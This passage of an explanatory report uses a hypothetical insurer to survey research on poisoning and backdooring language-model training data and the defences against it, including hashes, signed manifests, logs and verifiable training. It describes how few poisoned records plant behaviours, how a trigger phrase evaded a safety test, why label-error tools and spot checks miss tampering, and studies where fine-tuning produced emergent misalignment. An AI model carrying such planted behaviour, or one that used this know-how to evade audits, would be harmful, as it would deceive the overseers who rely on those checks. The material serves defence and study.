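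Even fewer poisoned records were enough to change a model with 7 billion parameters. The attack succeeded 58% of the time with five records and reached its full effect by 15. The planted behaviour was also less precise than in the experiments on Llama. In the smaller model, other references to the same series of technical documents triggered it 96% of the time on average, while references to other standards did so much less often. At the insurer, this imprecision might also benefit a garage with a similar name.

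Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, studied another triage task, in which a hypothetical security team uses a language model to dismiss false alarms. They took 1,000 synthetic security alerts and added 100 malicious ones from a user called Alice, which they labelled "benign". They fine-tuned two models on the combined data, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 4 billion. Both then dismissed every malicious alert from Alice in a separate test set of 100.

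The result is less striking when compared with the models fine-tuned on clean data. The larger clean model already dismissed 20% of Alice's malicious alerts and the smaller one 71%, so poisoning the smaller model only made a bad classifier worse. Poisoning also lowered the larger model's overall accuracy from 96% to 82.7%. A team with a clean model for comparison would notice that drop, but a team that compared the poisoned model only with the untuned one, which scored 18%, would see a large improvement. The alerts were also simple and nearly identical in structure, while real logs are messier.

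Some poisoned records have no trigger phrase. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which the task itself triggers the planted behaviour. In their main test, the task was to write a poem from a title, and the aim was to make the model include a particular year, animal, place or person. They added 10 poisoned records to 1,000 clean ones from 20 other tasks and fine-tuned 12 open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. For the insurer, the equivalent would be a few altered letters that train the assistant to recommend one repair firm whenever it drafts a letter about car damage.

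Averaged over all models and settings, the attack succeeded in 38.8% of the poems. Each of 11 models exceeded 70% when counting only the most vulnerable of its 16 settings. The averages on two story-writing tasks were lower, at 22.0% and 12.3%. The planted content appeared in fewer than 0.5% of outputs on unrelated tasks, and scores on standard benchmarks changed by about one percentage point.

The form of the poison mattered more than the size of the model. Mentioning the planted item five times in each poisoned record, rather than once, about doubled the success rate, and longer outputs were harder to poison. The paper also reports a success rate of 43.1% when training adapters and only 4.7% when training all the weights, and attributes the difference to dilution of the signal across more weights. Dilution may be part of the cause, but the adapters were trained at ten times the learning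 rate, which would by itself increase the influence of a small number of records. The comparison is therefore not a good reason to regard full fine-tuning as safe.

None of these three tests can show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned records or on their share of the file, because none varied the amount of clean data while holding the number of poisoned records fixed. The tests also used much smaller files than the insurer's. In the tests by Lelle and by Sun and colleagues, training went through the file about six times, so ten poisoned records there are closer to sixty in a single pass.

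### Medical misinformation

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a large public collection of pretraining text. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they matched clean models on the benchmarks that developers routinely use for medical language models.

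Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the study's figures for vaccines. One million poisoned tokens among 100 billion led to 4.8% more harmful content, and the 2,000 generated articles that contained them cost five dollars. The increase was modest, but it did not depend on a trigger, so it could affect anyone who asked about vaccines. The experiment concerns pretraining on web text and is not direct evidence about fine-tuning on an organisation's own records. It is more useful as a warning about tests, because a hospital that relied on the standard benchmarks would have accepted these models.

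The study also takes the older view that the number of altered records needed grows in proportion to the dataset. Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of a press report, quotes the researchers' estimate that a similar attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would require 40,000 articles, which is twenty times as many articles for twenty times as much text. This scaling is a reasonable but untested assumption for misinformation, even though the backdoor experiments might suggest that 2,000 articles would still be enough. As the formula for p shows, the two cases differ because ordinary web text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger but does contain a lot of accurate writing about vaccines, the amount of which grows with the dataset.

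By the same reasoning, someone who wanted the insurer's assistant to underrate all water damage, a common type of claim, would have to outweigh thousands of correctly handled water-damage claims, and 250 altered records would probably achieve little. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested a subtler kind of poisoning in *Phantom Transfer* and also found that success depended on the share of altered records rather than their number.

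### Behaviours that take more records

The low thresholds come from behaviours that are easy to learn: switching language, complying instead of refusing, or giving one label instead of another. More complicated behaviour requires more poisoned records. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to plant a hidden action in an agent. They confirmed that success depended on the number of poisoned records, not their share of the file. But no run with fewer than 750 poisoned records succeeded, even when they made up almost half the file.

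In pretraining, the gap can be much wider. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) reports an attempt to plant a complex agent behaviour in a model with 4 billion parameters. With 2,500 or even 50,000 poisoned documents, the model showed the behaviour on at most 1.4% of prompts that contained the trigger, even with 32 attempts at each. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, ten times that of the 50,000 documents, this rose to between 20% and 24% after the later stages of training. Each result comes from a single training run, but they are still a strong reason not to quote 250 documents as a general threshold.

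Routing a claim is a simple choice among three options, so it is one of the easier behaviours to plant in the insurer's assistant. An attacker would gain more from an assistant that could also issue payments and write to customers, but planting a sequence of such actions would probably take more than a few dozen records.

In all of these experiments, the researchers assembled the training data themselves, knew the trigger and could test for it. None of them carried out a complete attack on a real company. Anthropic argues that getting documents into the training data is harder for an attacker than producing enough of them. That is a fair point about web text, which developers select and filter, but a claims handler with permission to edit closed files can already alter the internal records used for fine-tuning. The handler does not, however, control the rest of the training as the researchers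 did. The insurer chooses the learning rate, may train on only some of its claims, and may have far more genuine claims from the garage than the handler knows about.

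## How tampering differs from poor data quality

The insurer's file probably contains other wrong records besides the 250 altered claims. Handlers misread descriptions and click on the wrong route, so a file of 100,000 claims may well contain thousands of honest mistakes. Most organisations already check for such mistakes, but these checks often miss tampering because they rely on assumptions about errors that an attacker can break on purpose.

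Data-quality reviewers treat errors as accidents. They assume that the errors are spread over the file, are mostly unrelated, and will lower the model's average performance if there are enough of them to matter. Security reviewers assume that a person chose the errors, knows roughly which checks the insurer runs, and wants average performance to stay normal so that nobody investigates.

### Two kinds of error and the test score

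Suppose first that nobody has tampered with the file, but 2,500 of its routes (2.5%) are wrong at random. The insurer holds out 10,000 randomly chosen claims as a test set to measure the trained model, and trains the assistant on the other 90,000.

The errors have little effect on what the assistant learns. Of every hundred similar claims, two or three have a wrong route, so the right one remains by far the most probable. The effect on the test score is larger, because about 250 of the test claims are wrong too, and the assistant loses a mark whenever it routes one of those correctly. If it really routes 94% of claims correctly, it will agree with the file on only about 91.7%:

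$$0.94 \times 0.975 \;+\; 0.06 \times 0.025 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \;\approx\; 0.917$$

The second term covers claims on which the assistant and the file happen to be wrong in the same way. They differ on roughly 830 test claims, and a handler who rechecks those will find nearly all of the 250 wrong routes.

Now suppose that the 250 altered claims are the only errors, and that another 25 claims naming the garage were correctly sent to review. About 25 of the altered claims end up in the test set, with the same false route as those in training. If the assistant pays 90% of the claims that name the garage, its decision matches the file on 22 or 23 of those 25, and the test counts each match as correct. A model trained on clean data would route most of the 25 correctly, and the test would count those answers as wrong. The poisoned assistant would score about 0.2 percentage points higher than the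 clean one on this test.

Correcting every route in the test set would reverse the result, but the poisoned assistant would score only about 0.2 points lower, which is within the variation caused by the random choice of test claims. The insurer would see the problem only if it scored the garage's claims separately, and it has no reason to single out that garage.

### Why a label-error tool finds one and misses the other

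*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a widely applicable method for finding wrong labels. It needs the existing labels (here, the routes) and a model's predicted probabilities for each record. Those probabilities must come from a model that was not trained on that record, so the file is usually split into four parts. A model is trained on three parts and used to predict the fourth, and this is repeated until every part has been predicted.

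The method then computes a threshold for each label j:

$$t_j = \text{the average predicted probability of } j \text{ among records labelled } j$$

Each label has its own probability threshold, to compensate for the model being generally more confident about some labels than others. A record is suspect if the model's probability for any label other than the one on file reaches that other label's threshold. The user can then remove the suspect records and retrain the model.

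For example, a handler might send a claim for a cracked windscreen to the fraud investigators by mistake. Thousands of similar claims are labelled "pay at once", so the model might give that label a probability of 0.96. If the threshold for that label is 0.90, the method flags the claim.

The method does not flag the altered claims, because the model has learned the false pattern from them. Each three-quarters of the file contains about 187 altered claims, which is probably enough to teach the model to link the garage with immediate payment. By the simplified formula for p in the discussion of clean data above, the model would give "pay at once" a probability of about 0.91 on claims that name the garage, which agrees with the altered routes. The method does flag the 25 genuine claims, because their route on file is "review" and 0.91 is above the threshold. An insurer that deleted every flagged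 claim would therefore delete the only evidence in the file against the planted rule.

The method fails here because of an assumption that Northcutt and colleagues state openly. They assume that each record's chance of having a given wrong label depends only on its true label and not on its content:

$$p(\text{label on file} \mid \text{true label}, \text{content}) = p(\text{label on file} \mid \text{true label})$$

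This is reasonable for many accidental errors. People mistake leopards for jaguars more often than for bathtubs, whatever else is in the picture. But in the insurer's file, among the claims that should have gone to review or investigation, 250 of the 275 that name the garage (91%) have a false route, and none of the others do.

Confident learning does well on the errors it was designed for. In a test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 20% of the labels switched, several versions of the method found between 86% and 96% of the wrong labels. Between 64% and 70% of the records they flagged were mislabelled. An image classifier trained on the cleaned data reached an accuracy of about 91%, compared with 78% to 79% for one trained on the uncleaned data.

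Real mistakes are harder to find. In ImageNet, a much larger image collection, people who checked 500 of the flagged images confirmed an error or other labelling problem in 58%. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors flagged in CIFAR-10 did not match those that people recognised. Somebody should therefore check flagged records before deleting them, even when the errors are accidental.

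The insurer could improve its chances of detecting the altered routes by getting the probabilities from a simpler model that uses the type of loss and the amount but not the free text. That model cannot learn anything about the garage, so some of the altered routes would stand out as mistakes. But most data scientists would choose the more accurate model, which uses the text. An attacker could also choose claims that a handler might have paid at once.

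### What changes in practice

The table compares the two kinds of work at the insurer. The 3% tolerance is invented.

| | Data quality | Protection against tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of errors | Haste, misunderstanding, faulty forms, outdated rules | Somebody's decision |
| Measure of success | Average accuracy on representative claims | No unauthorised change goes unnoticed; no planted behaviour |
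| Acceptable error rate | A tolerance that depends on cost, such as 3% of routes | None for deliberate changes |
| Who is responsible | Usually the claims department and the data team | Usually the security team and whoever runs the systems |
| Evidence kept | Error rates and the results of spot checks | Original records, edit and access logs, file hashes |
| After a finding | Correct the record and fix the form or instructions | Preserve the file, stop using it, and find out who made the change and what else they changed |

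A percentage tolerance works for accidental errors, whose harm grows roughly with their number, but not for tampering, because a few dozen chosen records may be enough to plant a behaviour in the model. If the insurer's file contained both the 2,500 random errors and the 250 altered claims, 2.75% of its routes would be wrong, and the file would still be within the tolerance.

Spot checks have a similar weakness. If a second handler rejudges 400 claims chosen at random, the sample will contain about ten of the random errors but on average only one altered claim, and there is a 37% chance that it contains no altered claims. Even if the handler finds one, it will look like another honest mistake. The normal response would be to correct that claim's route, which leaves the other 249 altered claims in place. If the system overwrites the old value, the correction also destroys evidence. The EU's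 AI Act has separate duties on data quality and on security, and an organisation that gives these to different teams needs a rule for when a quality finding goes to the security team.

### Outdated and one-sided records

Suppose the insurer's wiki still contains a withdrawn rule that handlers may pay any windscreen claim at once. A manager wrote the page and nobody has altered it, so it would pass a hash check. Training on it would teach the assistant an obsolete practice, which is a quality problem. But if the insurer has a business rule that a new policy replaces the old one, the page could also fail the NSA's definition of integrity.

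The old page may still be in the training file because someone forgot to remove it. If someone who profits from the old rule kept it there on purpose, that is an attack, even though the record is identical in both cases.

Accurate records can mislead if they are selective. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 50 pieces of advice and marketing copy for food supplements. Research supported every claim and every dose was within the range studied, but the text emphasised whatever favoured the product. After fine-tuning, the model pushed back less firmly against dangerous delusions, with its score falling from 0.74 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

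In one study, researchers trained a model on 200 dry, factually defensible answers about economics with a right-wing slant. Afterwards, 28% of its responses to open questions about social groups were extreme, up from 0%. Training on left-leaning answers to the same economics questions moved the model's answers to the left on many unrelated topics. Accuracy on a standard set of school mathematics problems stayed within one percentage point of the original model's. The study is a workshop paper and its main scores come from another language model, although multiple-choice questions that needed no such judge showed the same pattern across topics. Training on balanced answers about economics also moved the model somewhat to the right, so a slant in the training records is not the only possible cause.

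At the insurer, an analyst could leave out the garage's disputed claims and export only those that handlers had rightly paid. Every record would be correct and authentic, so checks on individual records would not detect the omission. A quality check for representativeness might detect it if reviewers compared the export with the claims system and investigated why certain claims were missing.

### Drift and manipulation

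Data change over time even without tampering, which is called data drift. For example, as repairs get more expensive and new kinds of car appear, the claims that reach the assistant come to differ from those it trained on. The NSA (2025) and its partner agencies consider it crucial to distinguish drift from poisoning. They say that gradual changes in a system's performance suggest drift, while abrupt and dramatic changes suggest an attacker, because attackers often want a large effect quickly.

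This is a sensible way to decide what to investigate first, but it can't establish the cause. The guidance's examples of drift include a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which would happen overnight. An attacker can also work slowly, and altering five closed claims a week adds up to 250 within a year. A backdoor causes no sudden change in average performance, however quickly the attacker inserts it.

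Mistaking tampering for poor data quality can make matters worse. For example, the usual remedy for drift is to retrain on recent data. If someone has tampered with that data, retraining puts the altered records into the model.

### Harm from data that nobody altered

Fine-tuning can damage a model even when every record is authentic and looks harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) took two chat models that their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned them on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the responses from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of responses that received the worst rating.

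| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The researchers suggest that the models may partly forget their safety training, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with it. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, so the training settings are part of the cause. Fraud was among the topics on which safety weakened most consistently, which is relevant to an insurer. Mixing in examples of refusals helped, but even with 500 of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on Alpaca still gave the worst kind of response 19.7% of the time.

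More recent studies also found that fine-tuning on ordinary data weakens a model's safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that 100 ordinary records were enough. Even after fine-tuning on the 100 records whose gradients conflicted least with safety, the models complied with more than half of the harmful requests in a standard test. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that mathematics, sentiment and programming data all weakened the safety of two older open-weight models, and that adding harmful records weakened it further.

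The size of the effect is much less certain. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, saw surprisingly large swings in safety scores after trivial changes to the experiment. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) shows that conclusions can also depend on the choice of benchmark and evaluator. The insurer can't determine its own risk from the table above and would have to test its own model before and after training.

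Bad data confined to one narrow task can also change how a model behaves on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, January 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. With GPT-4.1 the figure was about 50%. The researchers call this emergent misalignment and first reported it in February 2025.

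Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each record had asked for it, for example for teaching. The researchers therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intent the records imply. If so, a cleaning script could accidentally cause harm by removing a comment that marks code as a deliberately vulnerable exercise. The record would then show the assistant handing over flawed code without warning.

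*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) later extended the result beyond code, finding emergent misalignment after training on incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, among other subjects. Subtly wrong answers, which reviewers are more likely to miss, led to slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that insecure code lowered alignment in four families of models, including the more recent Qwen3.5.

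These experiments are a poor guide to how often an organisation's own records would have this effect. Most used data written by language models, and Betley and colleagues call for tests on data from other sources. They also cite a finding that at least 75% of the programming examples had to be insecure for the effect to appear. An ordinary company's code archive is mostly sound, with scattered flaws, so it is unlikely to approach that proportion.

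Accidental damage can also come to resemble a backdoor. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers took a GPT-4o model already misaligned by training on insecure code and trained it further on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. It then gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test. But a system prompt about coding, which resembled the original training data, acted as an unintended trigger and brought back substantial misalignment on two of the eight questions.

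Sometimes the harmful records have no visible fault. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a misaligned model that wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. This is another reason for the insurer to record which model wrote any generated text it uses for training, since even a careful reader may find nothing wrong with it.

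### Which controls serve both purposes

A claims manager might object that the distinction matters little in practice. Honest mistakes are certain and cost money every day, while there is no confirmed case of anyone altering an organisation's fine-tuning data to change its model. Money spent on better records pays off whether or not an attacker exists. The NSA's guidance partly supports this view, because its chapter on maliciously modified data also recommends ordinary quality controls such as removing duplicates, checking metadata and auditing for statistical bias.

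Controls that help against both accidental errors and tampering are the right place to start. A log of edits to closed claims helps an insurer trace both clerical mistakes and fraud. Comparing the exported data with the claims system exposes a faulty or sabotaged export script. Hashes reveal incomplete uploads and swapped files, and removing near-identical records limits both accidental duplicates and copies that an attacker has barely varied.

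Other quality controls do little against tampering. Average accuracy and label-error tools can miss it for the reasons above. When there are few poisoned records, the guidance also suggests adding enough sound data to outnumber them. This averages out random mistakes, but does little against the altered claims unless the new records mention the garage. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that content filters can catch openly harmful records but usually miss the benign ones that weaken safety. A falsified claim contains nothing offensive for a filter to catch either.

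Some security controls do not improve data quality. A digital signature can establish which handler approved a route, but the route may still be wrong. Restricting who can edit closed claims keeps intruders from changing them but does not correct existing mistakes.

A safety test after fine-tuning is still worth running because it can reveal the accidental damage that Qi and colleagues measured, but they also showed how an attacker can get past it. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that ended in three unusual words and 100 examples of refusals. The model gave the worst kind of response to only 4.2% of harmful requests in the standard test, but to 63.3% when the requests ended in those three words.

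## Verifying where data came from and that they are unchanged

Test scores may not reveal tampering, but the insurer can also check the records themselves. It can establish what every claim contained on a given date, record who changed it afterwards, and refuse to train on a file that does not match this history. These checks do not require anyone to judge whether a route is correct, and software companies have long used them to protect their code. However, they only protect data from the day the insurer starts using them, and the 250 claims may already have been false by then.

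### Hashes and hash trees

The insurer can use cryptographic hashes to check that its claims are unchanged, as some public image datasets do with their pictures. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns an input of any length into a hash of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single character of the input produces a hash that looks unrelated. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different input with the same SHA-256 hash.

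A single hash for the whole file can reveal a change but not its location. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, narrows it down. The program hashes each record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. With four records and a hash function H, where ‖ means joining two codes end to end:

$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34})$$

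Suppose the file stores "pay at once" as 1, "review" as 2 and "refer to the investigators" as 3, and someone changes the third claim's route from 2 to 1. The four-character hashes in this table are invented.

| Hash | Input | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | Chipped windscreen; 1 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| h₂ | Flooded kitchen; 2 | 03b9 | 03b9 |
| h₃ | Dented bumper, repaired at the garage; 2, later 1 | e45a | **58f2** |
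| h₄ | Stolen bicycle; 3 | 91d0 | 91d0 |
| h₁₂ | h₁ and h₂ | b6a7 | b6a7 |
| h₃₄ | h₃ and h₄ | 2f0c | **d913** |
| Root | h₁₂ and h₃₄ | 84e5 | **1ab6** |

Changing one character has changed the root. To find the changed claim, a program compares the old and new trees from the top down. The roots differ, so it looks at the next level, where h₁₂ matches and h₃₄ does not. Below h₃₄, only h₃ differs. In a tree of 100,000 claims, the path from the root to a single claim has 17 steps.

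The tree also lets an outsider check one claim without seeing the others. An auditor who holds only the root 84e5 can confirm the original third claim by recomputing the root from that claim, h₄ and h₁₂.

An extra space or a different date format changes the hash, just as a false route does. Similarly, resized pictures no longer matched the hashes in the public image datasets. The insurer therefore has to settle on one exact format before it hashes anything.

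### Signatures, manifests and logs

Someone who can replace the training file can probably also replace a hash stored beside it. A digital signature protects against this. The signer holds a private key, a secret number that a program uses to compute a signature for a particular file. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made for that file with that private key.

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, describes how to sign a model made up of many files, and says the same approach can work for datasets. At the insurer, a program would hash every file in the dataset and list the file names and hashes in a manifest. It would put the manifest into a standard form, so that the same content always gives the same text, and sign that text. Before training, another program would check who signed the manifest and whether the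 insurer trusts that signer for this purpose. It would then verify the signature and recompute every hash from the files on disk. The check would fail if any hash differed from the one in the manifest.

The checking program must also reject files that the manifest does not list. Otherwise, an attacker could add a file of poisoned claims to the folder without changing any listed file.

Someone who steals the private key could sign an altered file. One remedy is to keep keys only briefly. With Sigstore, an open-source signing service, a person or program logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that soon expires. But someone who has stolen a data engineer's password could also log in and get a certificate in the engineer's name.

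A manifest describes the data at one moment. To cover later edits, the NSA and its partner agencies want the original data signed, every revision signed by the person who made it, and each new version stored as a new entry. If a handler corrects the date on a claim, the system would keep the old claim and add the corrected one, with the reason and the handler's signature.

An attacker could still delete an embarrassing entry, so the entries belong in an append-only log, to which people can add but from which they cannot remove anything unnoticed. Each entry's hash includes the hash of the entry before it:

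$$h_t = H(h_{t-1} \,\|\, \text{entry}_t)$$

If somebody deletes or rewrites entry 40, its hash changes, and so does every later one. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute them all and produce a consistent new chain. To guard against this, the insurer can send the latest hash every day to somebody else, such as its external auditor. The administrator would then have to alter the auditor's copy as well. The log can hold hashes of the claims instead of the claims themselves, so that deleting a customer's data does not break the chain.

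Training files also change for legitimate reasons. For each version, the insurer can record the hash of the input, the version and settings of the script that produced it, and the hash of the output. A colleague can then rerun the script and check that the result matches. This would expose a file that someone edited after the export, but not a malicious line in the script, which would do the same thing on the second run. To look for such a line, a reviewer can read the script version listed in the record. Work done by hand is harder to verify because a second labeller may, in good faith, choose different routes.

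### Who may change the data

Signatures and logs are of little use if everyone in the company can make and approve changes. Access control starts with least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the permissions the task requires. At the insurer, least privilege would let handlers edit only open claims. The export script could read claims but not change them, and the training job could read only the approved version of the file.

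Some closed claims will still need correcting. Suppose 400 handlers can currently edit them. A stricter rule could let only handlers propose corrections and require one of ten supervisors to approve each one. None of these 410 people could then change a closed claim alone. An attacker would need an accomplice, a second stolen account or a careless supervisor. OWASP recommends separate roles for writing, reviewing and deploying the material that shapes an AI agent after its original training, including datasets of human feedback. It also suggests monitoring for suspicious edits, such as those made outside office hours.

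Programmers have a well-tested routine for such approvals, in which the author of a change submits it with a reason and a colleague sees the old and new lines side by side before accepting it. For data, the reviewer would see the old route, the new one and the handler's explanation. One changed route looks like an ordinary correction, so supervisors who review changes one at a time could easily approve all 250. A monthly summary by handler, garage and direction of change would give them a better chance of noticing the pattern, because dozens of changes to "pay at once" for the same garage would stand out.

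The person who administers permissions can usually grant themselves more, so a log of permission changes should go to a team that the administrator does not control.

### Formats for provenance

These records are more useful if other organisations' software can read them. An attestation in the in-toto format, which comes from software security, lists files with their hashes and contains a claim about them. CoSAI distinguishes claims about integrity ("this file has this hash"), provenance ("this process made this file from these inputs") and other properties, such as a test score. An identified person or system signs each claim, so others can stop trusting that signer if the claim turns out to be false.

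| Format | What it records | Status |
|---|---|---|
| in-toto attestation | Files with their hashes, and a claim about them | Established in software; the basis for OpenSSF Model Signing |
| SLSA provenance | Which build system made a file, how, and from which inputs | Version 1.0 appeared in 2023 |
| OpenSSF Model Signing | A list of files and hashes under one signature; the files can include datasets | Software version 1.0 appeared in April 2025 |
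| SPDX 3.0 dataset profile | How a dataset was collected and prepared, its intended use, known biases and sensitive content | Published in 2024 as part of a format for listing software components |
| CycloneDX machine-learning bill of materials | The models and datasets in a system, with descriptions of each | Part of CycloneDX since version 1.5 in 2023 |
| Data & Trust Alliance standards | Source, legal rights, privacy, date, data type, method, intended use and lineage | Version 1.0.0 appeared in July 2024; a successor reached draft stage in May 2026 |

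Google (2023) explains that a signature alone gives users confidence in a model but leaves some questions about it unanswered. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) adds a record of how the file was made. Its first level requires only that this record exist. The second requires a hosted build system to sign the record, and the third also requires that system to prevent the people running a build from forging it. The insurer could treat its export as a build, with the claims and script as inputs and the training file as output.

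Evidence of adoption is clearer for models than for datasets. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, using the Model Signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). OpenSSF reports that it has also integrated the format into Google's Kaggle platform. An insurer that downloads a signed base model can check that nobody swapped it in transit, but the signature cannot rule out a backdoor that was in the model before NVIDIA signed it.

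Descriptions of training data are less advanced. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) listed information about training-data sources as a planned feature. SPDX is an international standard for listing software components, but companies that use it for software do not necessarily use its newer dataset profile.

The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, designed its standards for datasets in general. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 19 of its affiliates, including Walmart, Pfizer and Mastercard, wrote the first version. Jotup's *Leading Corporations Introduce Data Provenance Standards* lists the eight fields the group proposed, which appear in the table. A committee at the standards body OASIS took over the work in 2025, with backing from Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat. The committee had eight voting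 members when one of them moved to release a draft for 30 days of public comment (OASIS, 2026). The draft is dated 7 May 2026.

IBM reports that in its own trial of the standards, the average time to clear a dataset for use fell by 58% for third-party data and by 62% for IBM's own data (Montgomery, 2024, *How IBM is gaining operational efficiency through enhanced data provenance transparency*). The company changed other processes and technology during the same eight months, so the standards may not account for the whole reduction. The figures also don't show whether IBM would notice an altered record. A form that names a dataset's source and date cannot reveal an alteration unless it is accompanied by a hash.

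### From the approved dataset to the finished model

A valid manifest does not prove that the training run used the approved data, because whoever controls the run could still have used other records.

The simplest evidence is a log of the training run. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a hash-chained log in which each entry contains the step number, the records in that batch, the current test results and a code that commits the trainer to the model's weights at that point. An auditor checks that the record identifiers match the approved dataset, that the chain is intact, that the first and last codes match the base model and the finished model, and that the reported results are consistent. The auditor can therefore detect later changes to the log. But the log does not prove that each training step was correct, so a dishonest trainer could record batches that it never used.

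Checking the steps themselves requires repeating them. Repeating a large developer's pretraining run is far too expensive to do routinely. The insurer's fine-tuning run has only 3,125 steps, and repeating it costs about as much as the first run.

Repeating a training run can produce different weights even when nobody has cheated, because computers round numbers as they calculate and the result can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Different types of graphics processor add in different orders, and the small differences grow over thousands of steps. An auditor who allows for these differences has to accept weights that are close to the originals but not identical, and researchers have forged training records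 that exploit this tolerance.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found a way to make the results match exactly. The trainer calculates with more digits than it needs and rounds each intermediate result. Where two processors might round differently, the trainer records which way it rounded, and the auditor copies that choice. The method gave identical weights on three types of NVIDIA processor, both for full training and for fine-tuning. The larger of the two models tested had 117 million parameters, whereas the model Mo and colleagues used for warranty claims had 8 billion.

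Exact repetition also makes disputes easier to settle. The trainer and the auditor each build a hash tree from the weights they saved during the run. If the roots differ, they search the trees for the first point at which the weights diverge, halving the range each time. If they saved the weights at each of the insurer's 3,125 steps, they would need about 12 comparisons. A judge could then repeat only the step where the weights diverged to see which of them is wrong. An organisation that owns its hardware can achieve exact repetition more easily, because on a single type of processor it can usually set the software to give the same result every time.

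### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a cheaper check, called proof of training data, for runs that are too expensive to repeat. The trainer gives a verifier the data, the training code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier then tests whether these are consistent with each other.

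One safeguard concerns the order of the records. The trainer must derive its random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, from the dataset itself:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \,\|\, H(d_2) \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, H(d_n) \,\|\, r\big)$$

Here d₁ to dₙ are the records, and r is a random number chosen by the trainer. The seed determines the model's initial weights and the order of training. If the trainer later claims to have used a dataset that differs by even one character, the formula gives a different seed and so a different order, which won't match the checkpoints. In fine-tuning, the weights start from the base model, so the seed would fix only the order and any random starting values in an adapter.

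Another test relies on the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just seen. For a record d and a checkpoint W, the researchers define:

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out records} - \text{loss on } d$$

A high M means the model does better on d than on records it has never seen. In the paper's experiments with GPT-2 (124 million parameters), M was on average highest at the first checkpoint after training on the record and then declined. If a trainer invents a checkpoint or skips many of the declared records, the rise in M is missing or too small. Testing 1% of the data was enough to reveal this, and the new checks used 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

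Undeclared additions are harder to detect, because the verifier can't measure M for a record it does not know about. When the researchers secretly added data to one segment of the run, either 50% more of the same kind of text or 5% of program code, the memory test did not detect it. The weights did move unusually far in that segment, and repeating the segment exposed the addition. But according to the paper, a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection, and the method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. It is therefore likely to miss a few dozen poisoned records added by a trainer. The method also requires the trainer to disclose the data and weights, and it does not work for reinforcement learning.

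In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) address undeclared additions by recording every update. Their software hashes each batch and computes a short fingerprint of the weights before and after the update. It signs these records, stores them in an append-only chain, and repeats a random 1% of the updates to check that the declared batch produces the recorded result. This lengthened the training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19%. Unlike Choi and colleagues' method, it reliably detected added sequences, as well as removed and substituted ones, at the levels earlier research suggests poisoning requires.

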